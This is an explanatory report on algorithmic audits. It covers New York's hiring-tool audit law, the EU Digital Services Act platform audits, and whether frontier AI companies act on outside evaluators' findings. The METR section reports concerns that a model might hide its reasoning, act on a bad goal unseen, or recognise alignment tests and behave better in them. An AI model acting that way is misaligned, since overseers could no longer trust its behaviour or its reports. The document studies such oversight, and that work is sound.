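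Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But auditors told Groves's team that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. One employer took down a report that showed two ratios below 0.8, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

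The law gives employers good reason to publish good audit results and hide bad ones. The fine for a violation is $500 to $1,500 a day, or at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published low ratio gives the plaintiff evidence. The published audits would therefore be skewed toward good results even if every auditor were honest.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examines a larger collection, with less favourable results. The researchers spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits published by November 2024, and 53% of them had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier count, because an audit can contain many ratios and only one has to be low for the audit to be included in the 53%. All the low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex. The law therefore made some unfavourable results public,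 but the researchers could find published audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500.

### Missing applicants and random scores

Many of these audits say little about what happened to real applicants. In 83% of them, the auditor didn't know the sex or race of some of the people the tool had assessed. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. Suppose a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and another x applicants are of unknown race. If all x belonged to the group, its true selection rate would lie somewhere between

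s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x).

For example, suppose the tool selected 40 of 100 applicants known to be Black and 50% of applicants in the group with the highest selection rate. The reported impact ratio is 0.80. If there are another 20 applicants whose race is unknown, the actual selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 33% to 50%, and the impact ratio from 0.67 to 1.

Some audits gave enough information to calculate how applicants of unknown background could affect the impact ratios. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios in those audits could have been below 0.8. This assumes that the applicants of unknown background all came from one group, which is unlikely. If they had the same mix of backgrounds as the other applicants, the figure would be 28%.

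Auditors can use test data when an employer doesn't have enough real data, and they did so in 16% of the reports. Some of that data was useless. In one case the auditor apparently produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, and in another every group had the same selection rate. Employers can also pool their data with other users of the same tool, so a company's audit might include few or none of its own applicants.

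Companies still advertised their results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", a clear case of audit-washing. The law requires a new audit every year, but the researchers found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

### What the auditors said

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners, who mostly liked the aim of the law but thought it worked badly. Their most common practical problem was getting data. The law binds employers, but the vendor often holds the data and may refuse to share it or cite a nondisclosure agreement. One auditor described having to be fairly aggressive with a vendor to get enough data for a proper audit.

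Auditors also have a lot of freedom once they get the data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the city's rules let them decide how to gain access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect. An audit can leave out data from certain periods if the report says so. One interviewee said that a dishonest auditor could easily choose the rows of a client's data that gave excellent results. Others described auditors guessing applicants' race or sex from their names, which the rules forbid. One client had no records of sex, so it assumed that half its applicants were women.

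There was little agreement on who counted as an auditor. In some early audits, the auditor was another department of the same company, which the employer considered independent enough. Several interviewees sold advice as well as audits, and two of them said the advice was more profitable. Others thought an auditor should never advise a client, and a few refused to call themselves auditors for that reason.

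Auditors also reported some improvements in the interviews. One said the process had got clients to discuss responsible uses of AI and write down how their systems worked. Another said that clients who had shared little data gave full access once the first results showed a problem. But these are auditors' accounts of their own work, and they don't show that applicants were treated more fairly.

### How the city enforced the law

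The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mostly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144. A New York State Comptroller review published in December 2025 found the first two years of enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller's staff tested the city's complaint line by calling it, and most of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The department had also checked 32 companies with published audits and found very few problems, whereas the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the quality of the audit, the data behind it and the auditor's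 independence. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and didn't have the resources to do much more than answer complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better tracking of complaints and closer reviews of audits. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up ways of finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations in the review.

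Those refusals matter more than the promises because an applicant can hardly complain about a tool that the employer never disclosed. A system based on complaints will therefore mostly miss the employers that hide the most. Sources also disagree about whether the department can investigate on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues say the law gives it no power to do so, whereas the Comptroller's review says the law allows such investigations but the department rarely conducts them.

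The department has since become more aggressive in general. Its new commissioner, Samuel Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the department now has more money, more staff and a new research division, and its early priorities include algorithmic decision-making. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (October 2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. Legislation listed on intro.nyc calls for a study of how automated employment tools affect the city's own employees.

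The department might not spend a bigger budget on checking hiring audits, since it has plenty of other work, such as tackling hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. A good early test would be whether it revisits the 17 potential violations the Comptroller identified.

### Yearly audits of large platforms in the EU

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to have an independent audit at least once a year. It gives auditors much stronger rights than New York's law does. A platform must let them see all the relevant data, enter its premises and get answers to their questions, and it must not try to influence their conclusions.

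Each platform still hires and pays its own auditor, and the EU's supervisory fee doesn't cover the cost. The law contains some of the usual safeguards. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, the same firm can't audit a platform for more than ten years in a row, and it can't sell the platform other services related to the audit in the year before or after. But a firm that wants to keep a client for ten years could lose a lot of income if the platform replaces it.

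Most of the auditing has gone to big accounting firms. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) cites EY's audits of Facebook, YouTube, Snapchat, Pinterest, Apple's App Store and several Google services. A firm of this size has enough people to audit a huge platform and depends less on any one client than a small AI auditor would. It is also likely to audit an algorithm much as it would a set of accounts.

Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) warned in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that traditional auditors might reduce ambitious methods for studying algorithms to standard procedures, or lose them among subcontractors and tight deadlines. The law asks auditors to judge with "a reasonable level of assurance" whether a platform meets all of its obligations under the Act. Accountants use that phrase for a high but not absolute degree of confidence. They have decades of experience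 applying it to balance sheets, but much less applying it to recommendation algorithms.

*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) describes how a draft of the EU's detailed rules adapted accountants' methods. Auditors would have to consider three risks: that the platform breaks a rule in the first place, that its own controls don't catch this, and that the auditor doesn't catch it either. In financial auditing, people often multiply the three together. If they were 50%, 40% and 25%, for example, the chance of a violation slipping through would be

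0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 5%.

An auditor can lower the overall audit risk by doing more testing, which reduces detection risk, the chance that the audit misses a problem. This works well when past audits provide a basis for estimating inherent risk, the chance that a problem arises, and control risk, the chance that the company's own controls fail to catch it. Nobody has such a record for the chance that a recommendation algorithm harms teenagers, so an auditor who put a number on it would mostly be guessing.

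Sampling is difficult for similar reasons. *Doing Audits Right?* argues that auditors should sample a platform's content and have lawyers assess it, using a method suited to each risk. If one post in a thousand is illegal, a random sample of 1,000 posts will contain about one illegal post, far too few to show how well the platform removes them. The auditor could instead sample where illegal posts are more common, such as among posts users have reported. But that sample would miss illegal posts that nobody reports, so the auditor would probably need both kinds of sample.

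### What the platform audits found and who has to respond

Platforms published the first round of audit reports in late 2024. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines EY's reports on Facebook and Instagram and KPMG's report on TikTok. It finds that the auditors' methods were inconsistent and that their checks of the algorithms lacked technical depth. It recommends adding tests with simulated users.

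One of the rules shows why testing with simulated users would help. Large platforms have to offer users at least one way of getting recommendations that isn't based on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to predict what they like. An auditor can check that the setting exists and read the company's description of how it works, but the software might not match that description. To test it, the auditor could create several simulated users with very different viewing histories, switch profiling off for all of them and see whether their recommendations still differ in ways that match those histories.

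Auditors must give one of three opinions: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion isn't positive, they must also recommend specific fixes and a timeframe for them, according to the text of the law in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) notes that the platform must then take the measures needed to carry out the recommendations. Within a month, the platform must report in writing what it will do and, if it rejects a recommendation, explain why and describe any alternative.

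This is a big improvement on New York's law, under which an employer can publish a very poor result and do nothing. It also leaves a record that the next auditor can check. But a platform can reply by promising to "review its processes", and readers of a redacted report may find it hard to tell whether that deals with the problem.

The European Commission receives the audit reports and can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the law. The Commission could use the reports to decide what to investigate, since each one lists the obligations that the platform's own auditor thinks the platform has failed to meet. But it can also demand information and investigate for itself, so a fine that followed a negative audit wouldn't show that the audit had led to it.

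The UK connects outside reviews to enforcement more directly. Under its Online Safety Act, the regulator Ofcom can use reports by a "skilled person", much like those in British finance. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann explain that these reports are meant to help Ofcom investigate a possible violation or understand a service's risks. Ofcom therefore has a particular question in mind before the work starts, which makes the answer harder to ignore.

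### Which features seem to have helped

| | Gender Shades | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public naming | Yes | Only if the employer publishes | Yes, with redactions |
| Clear criteria | Error rates for each group | A formula, but no pass mark | Broad legal duties |
| Duty to answer | None | None | Fix the problem or explain |
| Enforcer | None | City department, mostly after complaints | European Commission, with large fines |
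| Change in the product | Fewer errors in all three named products | Unknown; some employers dropped the tools | Hard to measure |

None of the three cases had all four features, and three cases are too few to separate the effect of one feature from the others. Gender Shades does not show that publicity works better than law, because its auditors picked a fault that was easy to understand, embarrassing and fairly cheap to fix, and the companies were competing for customers who could compare their error rates. A platform that would lose advertising money by changing its algorithm has much more reason to put up with bad publicity.

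Publicly naming a company may not be essential, since the maker of the biased healthcare algorithm worked on a fix after Obermeyer and colleagues brought it their findings. In both that case and Gender Shades, researchers measured a specific fault that the company could reduce by changing its product.

New York's law also produces numbers, but the employer decides whether its tool is covered, the auditor has a lot of freedom over the data, and the enforcer has rarely checked either decision. So public naming mostly affects the employers that volunteer. Lawmakers could fix much of this by requiring every employer that uses a hiring tool to say so and to file its audit with the city, whatever the result. The EU already has a duty to answer and the threat of a fine, and its weakest part is the criteria. Regulators could set specific tests for the most important duties, such as the test with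 simulated users.

Both laws could also require a second test, the cheapest part of Gender Shades. If auditors had to repeat the previous year's measurements in the same way, alongside some on new data, people could see whether a product had improved. New York's audits can currently use different data each year, and Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell whether a different result meant the tool had changed.

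## Do frontier AI companies act on what outside evaluators find?

The public record seldom shows frontier AI companies acting on what outside evaluators find. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, found no adequate public response to 86% of the serious findings it covered. It is much harder to tell how often companies fix a problem without saying so.

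### How the Belfer Center counted responses

Stephen Casper, who also led the 2024 paper on black-box access, and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports on frontier models. Government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations had published them between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers then narrowed down the findings:

| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
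| Adverse findings that may pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Those that also met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of the 179, those with a specific, proportionate and public response | 25 (14%) |
| Of the 179, those without one | 154 (86%) |

To be among the 211, a finding had to come from actual tests and concern a model or developer that readers could identify. The researchers used the developers' own published safety frameworks to judge whether a finding was a hazard, so companies can't easily object to the standard. Not all of the other 909 findings were reassuring. For example, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) notes that the UK's institute tested four leading models and published the results without naming the models. Outsiders can't check whether a company responded to such a result, however alarming it is.

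The study counts a company as having responded to a finding only if it made a specific change, such as altering the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. The company must also have documented the change publicly and said explicitly that the finding prompted it.

To see how strict this is, suppose a university team reports that a named chatbot will help plan a cyberattack if the user writes in a rare language.

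| What the company does | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Says that it takes safety seriously | No, because it names no change |
| Releases a new model that refuses, but doesn't mention the team | No, because it doesn't attribute the change |
| Announces a filter for that language and credits the team | Probably |
| Credits the team, but blocks only the exact prompts in its report | Only if the fix seems proportionate to the risk |

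The study is most likely to miss real fixes like the one in the second row. Two careful people could classify the fourth row differently.

The researchers also looked for signs that policymakers had used the findings. They found such signs for 40 of the 211 (19%), but only one case involved binding action.

### What public silence can hide

Companies have reasons to fix problems quietly. Crediting an outsider means admitting that their own tests missed the problem, and a detailed account of a new safeguard may help attackers get past it. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, so a reader may not learn who tested the model or what the company changed as a result.

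Some companies may never have received the finding. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, write that AI has no established system for reporting flaws. Many researchers don't report the flaws they find, or report them to only one developer when several have the same problem. Longpre and Appel propose a standard report form and a coordination centre that would send each flaw to every company it affects. Companies also had at most about three months to respond publicly to a finding from August 2026 before the study came out.

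The true share of findings that companies acted on could be anywhere from 14% to 100% if every documented response was genuine, and below 14% if some of the announced fixes didn't work. The 86% figure is therefore strong evidence that outsiders can't verify what companies do, but much weaker evidence that companies do nothing. The Belfer Center researchers conclude that there is limited public evidence that developers respond consistently, in ways that outsiders can verify and trace to the evaluation.

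A study with access to private records could narrow this range. Researchers could pick 50 of the 154 unanswered findings at random and ask the companies for the relevant engineering records, emails and minutes. The records and their dates would show whether the company already knew about the problem, fixed it because of the report, decided against a fix or never discussed it. If 20 of the 50 had led to a private fix, the estimated share of all 179 findings that companies acted on would be about 48%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 39% to 58%. However, companies that had acted on more findings would be the most willing to share their records, so a voluntary study would probably overestimate the share.

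Repeating the original tests on current models would be easier and would require no admission from anyone. Raji and Buolamwini retested the facial analysis products this way. A retest with new questions would show whether the fault is still there, but if the fault is gone, it would not show why.

### What Anthropic changed after METR's reviews

Anthropic's exchanges with METR are unusually easy to follow because METR describes successive drafts. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR says it read the unredacted drafts, interviewed key employees, requested further evidence and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about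 the report.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor. Anthropic resolved more issues than the totals fell by, because some issues in the final version were new and Anthropic had also dealt with points that METR raised in conversation.

One change can be traced to a recommendation from METR. Anthropic had redacted its evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. METR thought this evidence was important to the argument and recommended that Anthropic summarise it. The public report then included a statement that Anthropic had shared with METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods) used to train Opus 4. The estimate itself stayed private, which METR thought was appropriate.

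METR agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low, but Anthropic didn't satisfy it on everything. Part of Anthropic's argument was that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might act on a bad goal without mentioning it in its reasoning, and that Anthropic's tests might not reveal this.

In 2026, METR reviewed two versions of an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. Its main worry about the first was that the model might have recognised the alignment tests and behaved better in them. The tests had also missed some minor misbehaviour, so METR suspected they had missed more. It recommended deeper investigation of test awareness and hidden reasoning. It expected Anthropic to publish something close to the March version.

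METR was more critical of Anthropic's February argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Besides the weaknesses of the staff survey, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also objected that AI could greatly speed up research long before fully automating it, and asked for measurements that would give earlier warning.

By August, Anthropic was reporting on this kind of speed-up, with leading indicators in the private version of its report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also has sections on a new threshold for automated research and on changes to how people review such reports. This looks like a response to METR, but Anthropic may have had its own reasons, since the acceleration was becoming harder to ignore, so the cause is hard to tell even in this well-documented case.

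All these changes were to Anthropic's documents, and none would count as a mitigation under the Belfer Center's definition. A more accurate report can still lead the company's managers to a better decision, but only if they get it before they decide. METR said it would have been less confident about the sabotage risk if Opus 4.6 had not already been public for weeks without a major incident. Its agreement about automated research also depended on later test results and on the model's record since release, which was not available to anyone deciding whether to release the model.

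Government testers have prompted more direct changes. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both credited the US and UK government institutes with finding weaknesses in their safeguards, which the companies then fixed. Testers have good reason to report such weaknesses privately, at least until the company has fixed them. The Belfer Center's count starts from published reports, so it would miss any weaknesses that were never made public. The companies also choose which cases to publicize, and they are less likely to announce a weakness they have not fixed.

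*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* recommends that companies give detailed results to government institutes when publishing them would be a security risk. An institute could then confirm that a company had fixed a weakness, without explaining how to exploit it.

### Do voluntary evaluations give companies cover?

Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction want outside evaluations to stop, or at least to receive less funding. They argue that an evaluation protects people only if somebody has to act on a bad result. Otherwise the company can take credit for inviting outsiders and then ignore what they find. OpenAI says it wants outside testing to validate its safety claims and reveal blind spots, but also to "foster trust" in its own evaluations and safeguards. A company could gain that trust without acting on the findings.

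Companies' safety frameworks do little to prevent this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says they have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds or clear rules on who decides. If a framework doesn't specify who must act on a bad result, an evaluator may be unable to hold anyone responsible for ignoring it.

The critics also think evaluations put the burden of proof on the wrong party. A company can usually carry on unless an evaluator shows that its model is dangerous, so the company benefits from whatever the evaluator misses. Because experts disagree so much about the risks, the critics would require the company to prove that its work is safe before continuing. They add that evaluators take money and talented people away from campaigns for binding rules.

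This criticism also comes from people who aren't worried about extinction. Bak-Coleman dismisses predictions that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims", but thinks that evaluators' rules on independence make captured evaluations look respectable.

Defenders reply that a law requiring audits won't achieve much without tests and people who know how to run them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) argues that the science improves when more groups attempt rigorous evaluations, and that repeated tests let governments track changes in models and safeguards and adapt their response. Lawmakers may also be more willing to require audits if auditors already exist.

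Companies can generally sell a new product until a legislature decides otherwise, so the burden of proof falls on campaigners, who need evidence to persuade legislators. American drug companies did not have to prove that a new medicine was both safe and effective until 1962, after earlier laws had moved toward this requirement and a drug disaster had outraged the public.

METR's reviews partly answer the critics. Anthropic had to explain in writing why it thought its models were safe, and METR looked for flaws in the argument. This puts more of the burden of proof on the company than an ordinary capability test does. But the review was voluntary, and when METR found the February evidence inadequate, no rule required Anthropic to supply better evidence or withdraw the model.

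The Belfer Center's policy figures weaken the defenders' case if the main purpose of evaluations is to prepare for binding rules, since only one binding action came from 211 findings in about three and a half years. But laws take a long time to pass, and a count that follows individual findings could miss the broader influence of evaluation methods. Illinois's audit requirement, for example, depends on such methods whether or not any single finding inspired it.

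The critics are right that a voluntary evaluation doesn't oblige anyone to act. Their claim that evaluators have delayed stronger laws is harder to support, because nobody knows what the same people and money would have achieved in politics. Some organisations, such as AVERI, work on both evaluation and policy.

### What a duty to respond could require

Researchers at the Belfer Center compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that AI companies would respond to evaluators' findings more consistently if AI had similar formal arrangements for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up.

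US rules in three of these sectors show how such duties can work. In transport, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and recommends changes but can't order them. Within 90 days of receiving a recommendation, the transport secretary must answer in writing and give reasons for any refusal. This duty is mild, but it creates the public record that AI evaluations mostly lack.

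Drug regulation is stricter. FDA inspectors give a company a list of the problems they saw at its factory. The company has 15 business days to reply if it wants the agency to consider its response before deciding whether to issue a formal warning. The agency can then inspect the factory again to check whether the company made the repairs it promised.

In finance, the PCAOB keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls private for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm hasn't dealt with them by then. This approach would suit weaknesses in an AI model's safeguards, because it would give the company a strong reason to fix them without revealing them to attackers in the meantime. But 12 months would be far too long, because leading companies release new models every couple of months.

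The FRONTIER Act would give the largest developers 14 days to answer their assessor's recommendations. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending the full findings to the oversight body as well as the company, so that the company couldn't quietly drop a problem. They also want to publish combined findings, which could reveal faults that keep coming back after companies say they have fixed them.

GovAI wants voluntary assessments to produce detailed public reports, partly so that readers can judge whether a company's promised action would solve the problem. Evaluators could also keep a shared public list of serious findings, with the date the company received each one, the company's response and the result of a retest. If publishing the details would be dangerous, evaluators could state only that a problem existed and whether it had been resolved.
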